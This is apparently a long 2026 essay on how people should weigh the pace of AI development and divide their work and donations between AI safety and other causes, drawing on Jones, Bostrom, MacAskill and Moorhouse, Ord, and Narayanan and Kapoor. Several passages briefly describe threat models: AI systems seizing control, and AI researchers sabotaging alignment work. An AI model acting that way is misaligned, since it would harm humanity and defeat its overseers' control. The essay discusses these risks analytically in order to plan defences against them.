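|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 3, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a 3% risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of about 25%. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from more consumption but a great deal from another century of life. So if advanced AI would mostly make people richer, people in rich countries should accept very little risk for it. Poorer people have more to gain from consumption and might reasonably accept more risk.

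Jones also found that caring more about the future can increase the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less lowers the limit from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't change the death rate, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. This is a longtermist argument for haste only if the choice is between using AI now and never using it. If later generations could get the same medicine from a safer launch, they would lose almost nothing from a delay. Jones notes that waiting while safety improves may be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended his model, and corrected code from August 2025 showed that a pause was best in some cases.

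### Calls to slow down in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most extreme position. They regard superintelligence as almost certain doom and, as Bostrom describes their proposal, want an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. The 2026 calls for a slower pace, including the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, came from people closer to the industry.

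On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. The essay's emphasis differed from that of Amodei's earlier *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Häggström had criticised for insisting that companies had to push ahead.

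Others opposed a slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need one, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

METR's November assessment, published less than eight weeks after Amodei's essay, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The assessment mostly measures progress made before the essay, so it can't show whether Amodei's appeal worked, but it does show how quickly his own company had been speeding up.

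### Premises that favour speed or delay

Much of this disagreement is about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk of extinction, and how large a reduction a person would require to accept the delay. The table uses Bostrom's basic model to show the reduction that would justify waiting one more year if the risk is 20%. The last row instead uses the exchange rate from *Astronomical Waste*.

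| Whose interests or view | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 8 percentage points |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 2 points |
| Hannah's son, with about 75 years left | 1 point |
| The average person, if AI would add only 20 years of life | 0.3 points |
| Someone who counts all future generations | a ten-millionth of a point |

People who expect enormous medical gains, care mainly about those alive now and doubt that safety research is making much progress have good reason to want the explosion sooner. Those who expect smaller gains, or give even modest weight to later generations, should accept a year's delay for a smaller reduction in risk than the first group would require. But anyone who thinks a slowdown would put less careful developers in the lead should oppose it, however much they care about the future, because they would expect it to raise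 the risk.

A brief pause just before full deployment appeals to people on both sides, because that is when a year of work might lower the risk by several percentage points. Such a pause is possible only if developers can tell when they have reached that stage and can trust their rivals to pause too.

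## Deciding what has to be done beforehand

Whether people want the explosion sooner or later, they have to decide which work to do before it comes. An important problem is urgent only if waiting makes it harder to solve. Dementia ruins millions of lives, but if AI will soon search for treatments far faster than people can, another year of human research may matter little in the long run. By contrast, a law that stops a president from turning a robotic army on voters has to be in place before the army exists.

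### Ten grand challenges

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge as a development whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. They list nine kinds and leave a tenth place for surprises:

- AI takeover: AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests seize control.
- Destructive technologies: these include engineered diseases, much larger nuclear arsenals and drone swarms. One lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.
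- Concentration of power: a dictator with loyal robots no longer needs human supporters, who might desert.
- Value lock-in: a regime or a religion makes its values permanent, for example by altering its followers so that they can't change their minds.
- AI agents and digital minds: societies have to decide who is liable for what an AI agent does, and whether AI systems have rights. If every copy had a vote, most power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest.
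- Space: the first country or company to take the solar system's resources could come to dominate the others without attacking anybody.
- Competitive pressure: whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety pulls ahead, and careful rivals lower their standards to keep up.
- Damage to public reasoning: AI persuades people of falsehoods, or people grow so wary of persuasion that they ignore good advice.
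- Abundance: enormous wealth reaches everyone, or only the owners of the machines.
- Unknown developments: people in 1925 could not have foreseen most of the following century's.

Work on one challenge can make another worse. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project would ease the race between companies but concentrate power. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to seize power by force, but would also give them more power by legal means.

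Nobody can work on all ten problems, and some people who expect superintelligence would work only on alignment. They argue that if the first superintelligence is misaligned (its goals are not the ones its developers intended), it will take over and the other nine problems won't matter, whereas an aligned one could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some of the problems on their list, but not for most.

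### Leaving a problem to later AI

Under their test, a problem can wait for more capable AI if it arises only once that AI exists and if there will still be a chance to act then. A problem that fails either condition needs work now.

A takeover by people fails the first part. It requires less capable AI than a takeover by AI does, because the plotters already have some power and only need the AI's help. If they succeed, they will also control the superintelligence that everyone else hoped would restore the balance of power.

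The second part fails for several reasons. Early rules set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Institutions and treaties take years to build, and the politicians and executives in office when an explosion begins will often have taken their posts years earlier. People are also most willing to share power before anyone knows who will end up with it.

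Alignment research is the hardest of the obvious cases to classify. People can safely leave it to AI only if they have an AI they can trust, and they need the research to know which AI that is. But this makes only part of the field urgent. Before a company hands its research to AI systems, it has to be able to detect whether they are sabotaging it. Work on later, far more capable systems can wait for help from the first ones, provided somebody has checked those. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system in front of them, which supports the same division.

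Agreements to share power can't wait until one country is almost certain to win the race to superintelligence. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China has 20%. Both should prefer a deal that guarantees them 80% and 20% of the resulting power and wealth to a race for everything, because the first fifth is worth much more to a country than the last. If a share is worth its square root, for instance, the deal is worth 0.89 to the United States and the race only 0.8, while China gets 0.45 instead of 0.2. But if the American chance of winning rose above 89% during the race, the United States would do better to refuse that deal.

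Signing an agreement may not be enough, since whoever wins the race to superintelligence could ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and they hope AI will help. If that help comes only after it is clear who is leading, the deal will never be both attractive and enforceable at the same time. Developing ways to verify an agreement is therefore as urgent as negotiating one.

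MacAskill and Moorhouse give the search for new drugs as an example of work that can wait. If human researchers would find a drug in 2034 and AI would find it in 2036, the earlier search helps only those who fall ill in between. But a study that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, however clever the analyst is. They recommend collecting good data and framing precise questions now, so that AI can help sooner. In a study at her hospitals, Hannah could delay the analysis more safely than the recruitment of patients.

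Some early work also affects who gets help from AI and what kind of help they get. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best models. Developers have to decide beforehand what an AI should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution, because nobody will want to start that discussion once the order has been given.

### A rule for waiting

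Suppose an hour of work will be *m* times as productive later, with AI's help, and let *q* be the chance that the work will still be possible then and that people will use the result. An hour of later work is then worth *m·q* hours of work today, so it is better to wait if *m·q* is above 1 and to act now if it is below.

With *m* = 10 and *q* = 0.05, the product is 0.5. An hour now is worth two hours later, even though the later hour would get ten times as much done. The invented figures below show how the rule might sort the three cases, with alignment research split into its urgent part and the part that can wait:

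| Work | *m* | *q* | *m·q* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to share power | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Act now |
| Checking the first AI researchers for sabotage | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Act now |
| Aligning much more capable systems | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | Wait |
| Searching for drug candidates | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | Wait |

People who are impressed by AI tend to think about *m* and forget *q*. An AI adviser might design an excellent constitution in an afternoon, but that won't help if the people in power don't ask for one or don't follow it.

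The rule is crude because it leaves out harm that happens during the wait and treats each kind of work as all or nothing, although an early hour on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in the explosion, but they still want a few people to develop expertise in it now. The rule also depends on people's work still being needed later. If millions of AI systems are searching for drugs in 2036, Hannah's help will add almost nothing, however productive she has become.

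### Ord on early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked when different kinds of work are most valuable, without assuming that AI would do any of it. His main reason for waiting is that people can foresee the near future better than the distant future. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then learn that a different kind was the danger or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

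Four considerations favour starting early:

- Course setting: if a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner somebody turns it round, the less effort it wastes.
- Self-improvement: a person who studies at 25 can use the skills for longer than one who studies at 50.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of other people's work later.
- Serial depth: builders can't start the tenth floor before the ninth, and some research has to go in stages too. Ord was least sure of this one, because business examples suggest that a couple of years' head start is enough.

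He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks has less than a tenth of its later value if done too early, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth for the following decade, and more research on specific risks afterwards. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives a new field credibility.

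One commenter replied that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord's exception partly covers this. But the commenter also thought that people learn things by trying that they can't learn by planning, which weakens the case for a whole decade of groundwork.

That decade ended in 2024. Ord was relying on surveys that put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, so he had 25 to 35 years to divide up. Given the faster forecasts of 2026, his reasoning now favours specific research. Hannah's middle mixture gives a 34% chance of an explosion by the end of 2030. If a project would be useless after the explosion, postponing it to 2031 makes sense only if it would then be more than 1.5 times as productive (1 divided by 0.66). Under her fastest mixture, the threshold is 2.3 times.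 Ord's factor of ten would still favour waiting in both cases. But that factor seems too high for most of researchers' work now, because they can experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about and so are much less nearsighted than they were in 2014.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples of work suited to an early or a late intelligence explosion. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if little time is left. A strong AI safety community in China matters more if the explosion comes late, partly because it takes a long time to build. People still can't postpone building it, because a project that takes ten years and has to be ready in 2036 must begin now.

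### Cook and Corlouer on when to spend

Money raises the same problem, because a donor who waits can earn a return. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, estimated at about $4 billion. Each year the funder divides spending between research, which makes AI safer if the funder's side controls the AI, and influence over the people who build it. The unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

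Spending has diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research in a year, and for influence the figure is 1.15. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, so a funder can't simply buy it early and keep it. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−δt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that things go well if it arrives then. Q rises along an S-shaped curve with the research and influence accumulated by that time, so the first preparations achieve little, the middle ones a lot and the last ones little again. The discount rate δ is 2% a year and mostly reflects the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

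These are the average shares of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. A range means the essay gives more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending in 2022 was no more than 3%. The bottom row shows the effect of the S-curve. When the problem is hard, a funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all, while one with decades before AGI does better to save up and reach it later. Spending too slowly also does much more harm when time is short. Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, the best schedule scores 39% higher at medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but less than 2% higher in the hard case with a 2050 median.

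They also tried adding a "fire alarm", a period of notice before AGI arrives. A year's notice, with a fifth of the money available to spend during it, raised the score by 56%. Oddly, it also increased the best rate of spending beforehand.

The results depend on about 40 inputs. Cook, who chose the values, says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes no more. The model barely accounts for research that other people fund, which he and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and gives no value to money left over afterwards. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it strange that the heaviest spending comes after the most probable arrival date, and wondered if that counted against the whole model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in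 which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely soon.

Both models imply that a funder who expects AGI sooner should spend faster, but they can't establish much more than that. A later event supports the same conclusion because it showed that saved money can be lost. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as effective altruism's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. In Cook's model, halving the starting money lowers the score, a discounted probability of success, from 0.32 to 0.22.

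The model fits Hannah's forecasts badly because it uses a distribution of dates with a single peak, while hers has one cluster of probability before 2031 and another spread over several decades. A funder with similar beliefs might set aside one budget to spend by 2030 and another to invest, instead of spending at the rate the model gives for a median date of 2040.

### Karnofsky's vigilance

People often can't tell whether a step helps, let alone when to take it. In *Call to Vigilance*, the last in a series of essays on why this may be the most important century, Karnofsky describes feeling "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance" together and doesn't make the usual call to action. He advises readers to take robust actions where they can (steps worth taking on most of the disputed forecasts and moral views) and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. They can learn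 about AI and relevant policy areas, move their careers closer to them, and meet others who share their concern.

This is close to Ord's advice to build skills and numbers first. Karnofsky also warns against rushing to "do something" and then moving on, as people often do after signing a petition or making a single donation. But when he wrote this, he thought transformative AI had only a little more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 34% chance by 2030 has less time to prepare and needs to know how to recognize when to act.

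### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would question the urgency. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further in risky work. A widely used program for detecting sepsis in hospitals seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions, which doctors write only after they suspect sepsis.

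They don't deny that AI methods can improve quickly, but they claim that the effects will arrive slowly because organisations have to change first. This argument is stronger for hospitals than for a company that uses AI to build more AI and can change its habits within months. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a self-improvement loop will probably begin within two to ten years and make calculations about slow adoption irrelevant.

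Narayanan and Kapoor also reject cost-benefit analysis based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can count past accidents, but nobody has comparable cases for superintelligence, and estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This is a good standard, but a government with a limited budget still has to judge which dangers are likely enough to prepare for.

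They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to reduce the damage. They divide the measures into four groups. Three should help whatever happens: protecting democratic foundations such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, and preparing defences such as early-warning systems. At Hannah's hospitals, a tested plan for treating patients while the computers are down would be one such measure, because it would help in an attack by AI systems and also in the next ordinary ransomware attack.

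The fourth group includes promoting competition and releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor say these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend them, cautiously and with readiness to change course. Recommending open models is hard to reconcile with their own standard, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

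Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case against limiting advanced AI to a few organisations. Such limits are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, they concentrate power, and they leave everyone exposed to the same flaw if a widely used model fails. In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they also discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. This reluctance is a serious problem for their argument, because if governments don't build the defences, the alternative to restricting AI is no protection.

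### Steps on which both sides agree

In November 2025 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out what they agreed on. The colleagues included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who expect far faster change. Both sides support these steps:

1. Fund research on alignment, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build other safeguards too.
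2. Don't let current AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on their own.
3. Require AI companies to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test systems during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
4. Build enough expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.
5. Let useful AI products spread through the economy, which also helps defenders learn to use them.
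6. Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and make sure that news of rapid progress quickly reaches the public.

These are the best candidates for robust action, because people who disagree about almost everything that comes later still want them. But Kokotajlo and Lifland think safeguards without alignment will fail against AI much more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on such safeguards. The joint article in Asterisk also predicted that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

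*Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), addresses the fourth step. It argues for building government capacity now so that officials have more choices later. The argument requires only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, so Hannah could accept it under any of her mixtures.

The world is still far from the sixth step, as shown by the four months it took for the public to hear that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold.

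### Haste and endless preparation

People who take all this seriously can still act too fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the tempting shortcut of speeding up work on algorithms now, so that less room for improvement remains when AI takes over the research and the explosion is more gradual. If they have misjudged how much room there is, this would only bring the danger closer, and nobody could take the discoveries back. A hurried space treaty could lock in bad rules for another 60 years. They suggest that it would be safer to make the rules temporary, or to have them take effect only once an explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

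The easier a step is to reverse, the less certain you need to be before taking it. Someone who supports a campaign can stop next year if it turns out to be useless, so they don't need to be sure now that it will help. Someone who releases a powerful open model needs to be much surer, because they can't take it back.

Other people never stop preparing, because they can always find another course to take or another person to recruit. Every year, they can use Ord's argument for growth to justify one more year of preparation. *Radical Optionality* warns that disagreement among experts also tempts people to delay, although delay has its own risks. People who wait until they are certain of an intelligence explosion will probably not act before it begins.

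One remedy is to decide in advance what will end the preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an agreed trigger, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without a trigger, each small advance seems too small to justify changing plans. But a company may pass that point months before outsiders hear of it, so a trigger needs a date as well. If Hannah has only read and gone to meetings by the end of 2027, she should start on one of the robust actions.

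## Dividing effort between this and other problems

People who have chosen a robust action still have to decide how much effort to put into it, since the same time and money could go to work on malaria, factory farming, climate change or the harms AI already causes. Few people who take an intelligence explosion seriously are certain it will happen, so most of them will want to divide their effort, and they can use a simple rule to decide roughly how.

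### A rule for diminishing returns

In most causes the first million dollars does more good than the hundredth, because funders take the best opportunities first. The simplest model is logarithmic, in which every doubling of a cause's budget adds the same amount of good. If a cause has weight *w* and receives a share *x* of all the effort, it produces w · log x, and the next dollar there does good in proportion to w/x. The best split makes the next dollar equally useful in every cause, because otherwise moving money between causes would do more good. So if the weights add up to 1, each cause should get a share equal to its weight.

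Suppose AI deserves 80% of the effort if an explosion is near and 10% if it isn't. Someone whose credence in a near explosion is *p* should average the two:

AI's share = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

A 30% credence in an explosion gives AI 31% of the effort, and a 60% credence gives it 52%. Under Hannah's three mixtures, the chance of an explosion by the end of 2030 is 15%, 34% or 57%, which gives AI a share of about 21%, 34% or 50%. The share rises gradually with her credence, whereas her all-or-nothing decision about the master's course flips at a threshold.

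The 80% and the 10% are guesses, and they affect the split more than the dates do. A longtermist might say 95% and 60%, while someone who doubts that money can reduce the risk might say 30% and 5%. At Hannah's 34%, the longtermist would put 72% of the effort into AI and the doubter would put in 14%. That gap is twice the gap between her slowest and fastest mixtures.

### When the rule fails

The rule treats the case where an explosion is near and the case where it isn't as equally important. If twice as much good is at stake when an explosion is near, AI's share of effort at a credence of 30% rises from 31% to 42%.

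The ideal split between AI and other problems applies to everyone's combined effort, not to each person's. If other donors already give AI more than its share, Hannah should give all of her $4,000 to something else, and if they give it less, she should give it all to AI. Dividing her own money in the ideal proportions would be a common mistake, though a harmless one at her scale.

Returns may not be logarithmic either. GiveWell tries to fund every programme above a threshold of cost-effectiveness, and in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) it reported lowering that threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6. Its grants were growing from $418 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion or so in 2026. If returns were logarithmic, spending 2.4 times as much should have cut the value of the last dollar to about 3.3 times the benchmark. A drop to 6 fits a value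 inversely proportional to the cube root of the budget, though part of the explanation is that GiveWell had doubled its research staff over two years and found more good programmes. When returns fall this slowly, the best split is much more lopsided. If returns fell at this rate in both causes, weights of 31 and 69 would put only about 8% of the money into AI.

In a new field, returns to additional effort can rise before they fall. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives an example. In 2019 the organisation, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained people for AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. A funder who spreads money evenly over twenty untested ideas may give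 each of them too little to grow that much.

A person's time is harder to divide than money, because someone who spends a third of the week on AI safety may never learn enough to be useful. A group of a hundred people can instead have 31 of them work on it full time.

### Quick benefits and slow ones

The possibility of an intelligence explosion also affects the choice among other causes, even for people who never work on AI. Suppose a programme's benefits are spread evenly over 30 years, and there is a 50% chance that conditions change so completely after year 10 that the remaining benefits no longer matter. The expected loss is 0.5 × 20/30, or a third of the programme's value. A programme that delivers all its benefits within ten years loses nothing. So, before accounting for this risk, the slower programme has to look 1.5 times as good as the quicker one to be worth choosing.

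With her middle mixture, Hannah should lower her estimate of the slow programme's value further. If the programme starts in January 2027 and her probability of an intelligence explosion reaches 60% by 2056, that estimate falls by about 45%.

Deworming is a real example, because much of its expected value comes from children earning more as adults. GiveWell discounted future earnings by 4% a year when the post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI is transformative AI) argued that the rate was too low. Deworming becomes 19% less cost-effective at 5%, and 45–46% less at 7%. Raising the rate from 4% to 7% amounts to adding a 3% chance each year that the later benefits vanish. Hannah's mixture implies a chance of about 10% a year until the end of 2030 and about 2% a year in the 2030s, so no single discount rate suits her well.

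*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* models a funder who chooses between fast and slow projects. With earlier AGI dates (a 50% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2040), the funder spends more on the fast ones. The post tentatively recommends that funders discount slow projects accordingly and spend a little sooner. The economist Tyler Cowen (2024) disagrees. He thinks philanthropists should have long horizons anyway, so they needn't worry much about how quickly AI transforms the world. That is good advice about institutions that would outlast an intelligence explosion, but it isn't a reason to fund a project whose benefits would disappear.

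It is uncertain how much of a programme's value would disappear. An explosion may be slow to affect the poorest countries, and a programme there would then keep much of its value. Saving a life could even become more valuable, since a child protected by a bed net in 2027 might live to benefit from the medicine that Bostrom expects. But if an explosion kills everyone, that child loses most of the years the net would have added.

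The same reasoning sorts projects within a cause:

- Climate: a cut in emissions does good for a century or more. If its benefits were even over 100 years, the same 50% chance of upheaval after year 10 would remove 45% of them. Protection against next summer's heat would lose nothing.
- Animals: farmed chickens live for weeks or months, so better conditions help quickly. Coefficient Giving projects that reforms it has supported will improve the lives of another 10 billion animals over ten years. But some advocates would rather prepare for advanced AI, because they doubt that persuasion alone will ever end factory farming.
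- Disease: an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, says in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that the timelines don't affect their daily work. This is reasonable, as nets pay off within a few years.

AI also creates new ways to spend money on reducing poverty. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, with 40% for education, 40% for health care and 10% each for agriculture and digital projects such as language data, according to L.A. Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026). Speech recognition fails less than 6% of the time in English and over ten times as often in Yoruba. A diagnostic app does little for a clinic that has no medicine, and Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* advises funders to pay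 for local infrastructure and staff along with the AI tools, and not to favour a project merely because it is new.

### 80,000 Hours' bet on AI

In March 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours decided to put nearly all its new effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still researched many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it explained that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that people could still influence it before laws and norms settled, and that it had too few staff to cover AI well alongside everything else. It kept its old articles online but would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI.

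80,000 Hours called this a bet that might fail, and acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. People in other fields might choose projects that produce benefits sooner.

One commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, with the old one continuing under its own name. The commenter argued that new projects could not quickly replace thirteen years of trust and search rankings, and that if catastrophe is close, the world still needs people to reduce suffering "in the time we have left". Staff replied that they had to decide how to use the people and website they already had, and that they were grateful to those who do such work.

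Others worried about what would happen if the dates were wrong. The commenter untanglerfish wanted 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum. Someone else complained that the organisation was treating the search for the best cause as finished. Arden Koehler, who works there, answered that organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

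The allocation rule partly supports 80,000 Hours. An organisation can put everything into AI without being certain of an explosion, as long as the world puts in too little overall. But by the same reasoning, somebody else must advise people on the other causes. The announcement named two smaller organisations that give careers advice outside AI, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, though the commenter doubted that such projects could fill the gap in the short term. The commitment untanglerfish wanted would have had little downside. Since January 2026, 80,000 Hours has replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before.

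### MacAskill's wider agenda

Seven months after the announcement, MacAskill argued for a different change of direction in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He wrote that some people in the movement thought it had done its job by drawing attention to AI and could now fade away, while others wanted to go back to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that effective altruists keep their existing causes and add the more neglected grand challenges, such as seizures of power by people and the governance of space, as well as work on the character of AI systems.

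He suggested, as a rough guide, that about 15% of people in the movement work mainly on these newer problems for now, rising to 30% or more, and that at least half consider moving into them within a few years. The newer problems would also take up 30% or more of introductory courses.

His main reason is that other work is more neglected. Technical safety researchers have training programmes and, at some companies, start on around $1 million a year including shares, while public campaigners earn far less and get more abuse. He also thinks the newer problems suit students. A 20-year-old in 2025 would need about three years to become useful, which is too late to help with alignment if AGI comes very soon, but many of the other problems would remain.

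MacAskill concedes that the new fields can't yet take many people, because they have few organisations to join. He expects most of those interested to follow other careers for now and switch when the fields are ready. His argument is also weaker for someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing it would then matter more than almost anything else. However, he says that some people who think a takeover is much more likely than he does still agree with him.

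One respondent warned against moving people out of fields where they have spent years building skills, noting that most of the largest charities are over fifty years old. MacAskill answered that he expects more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so he would be surprised if priorities chosen beforehand stayed right throughout. Both points seem correct, and together they favour asking newcomers to take up the new problems before asking experts to leave the old ones.

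### How large funders divided their money in 2026

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has greatly increased its spending on AI (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026) without taking money away from global health.

| Funder and field | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
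| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | over $150 million for part of the year |
| GiveWell, global health | $418 million | about $1 billion expected |

In 2024 the first row was only $168 million. The new grants include $160 million for Resolution, an alignment research organisation, and over $70 million for Redwood Research. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates. This division suits a forecast like Hannah's, in which the dates fall into two clusters.

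For a small donor, this growth weakens the case for AI safety. If returns are logarithmic, a sixfold increase in spending since 2024 means the next dollar does a sixth as much good as it did then. If returns diminish as slowly as GiveWell's seem to, it does a little over half as much. Earlier explosion dates and better research opportunities strengthen the case, and nobody has measured the net effect. But Hannah shouldn't rely on 2022 comparisons between AI safety and malaria nets.

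Coefficient Giving is spending faster on malaria as well. It first set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and raised that to $1 billion in July. On 30 November, it announced a further $3.5 billion, of which $2 billion is for malaria (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Reid expects many new donors to take up the best opportunities, so he wants to save lives now while it is cheaper. Charities also need time to grow before they can use much larger sums.

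Much of the new money would come from shares in AI companies. When Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One estimate puts the intended giving added by leading AI companies at $37 billion a year or more. But many employees can't sell most of their shares until next spring, and the price may change by then. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent relayed an estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

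A crash in AI share prices would probably come with slower AI progress, so AI safety would lose money when it needed it less. Malaria charities could also lose money, but they would need as much as before. Coefficient Giving, for example, has promised the Against Malaria Foundation future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments.

### Spreading money across moral views

The allocation rule needs a common unit of good, and people who disagree about ethics don't share one. If Hannah multiplies each moral view's estimate of value by her credence in that view, longtermism will usually determine the allocation even if her credence in it is low, because its estimates are so large. One alternative is worldview diversification, which means dividing the money among moral views in proportion to their plausibility and spending each share by that view's standards. She might give $2,000 to the interests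 of people alive today, $1,200 to the long-term future and $800 to animals.

Coefficient Giving takes a similar approach. It tries to make the next dollar equally valuable wherever it is spent within a cause, and sometimes across causes, but its chief executive admits that some budget decisions between worldviews are zero-sum.

A donor with mixed moral views who gives each view a separate budget can get a result that is worse on every view. Suppose the donor splits the money equally between two views. On the first, a dollar does 10 units of good if spent on AI safety and none if spent on bed nets. On the second, those values are reversed. On both, a dollar spent on pandemic prevention does 8 units of good. Spending one dollar on AI safety and one on bed nets then does 10 units of good on each view, while spending both on pandemic prevention does 16, because both dollars count on each view.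 The donor should therefore look for good compromises before splitting the money.

The other weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a separate view. If longtermists divide into two schools, they shouldn't get twice the money, but the method doesn't prevent that. Even so, the method is probably better than giving everything to the problem with the highest estimated value.

### The claims of people who suffer now

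Some people object to this whole way of dividing effort. AI systems already discriminate, spread falsehoods and make mistakes that hurt patients, and over four million young children die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries. On this view, such people have a stronger claim on our help than anyone has against a danger that may never arrive. (Whether talk of extinction actually distracts people from present harms is a separate question, which experiments can test.)

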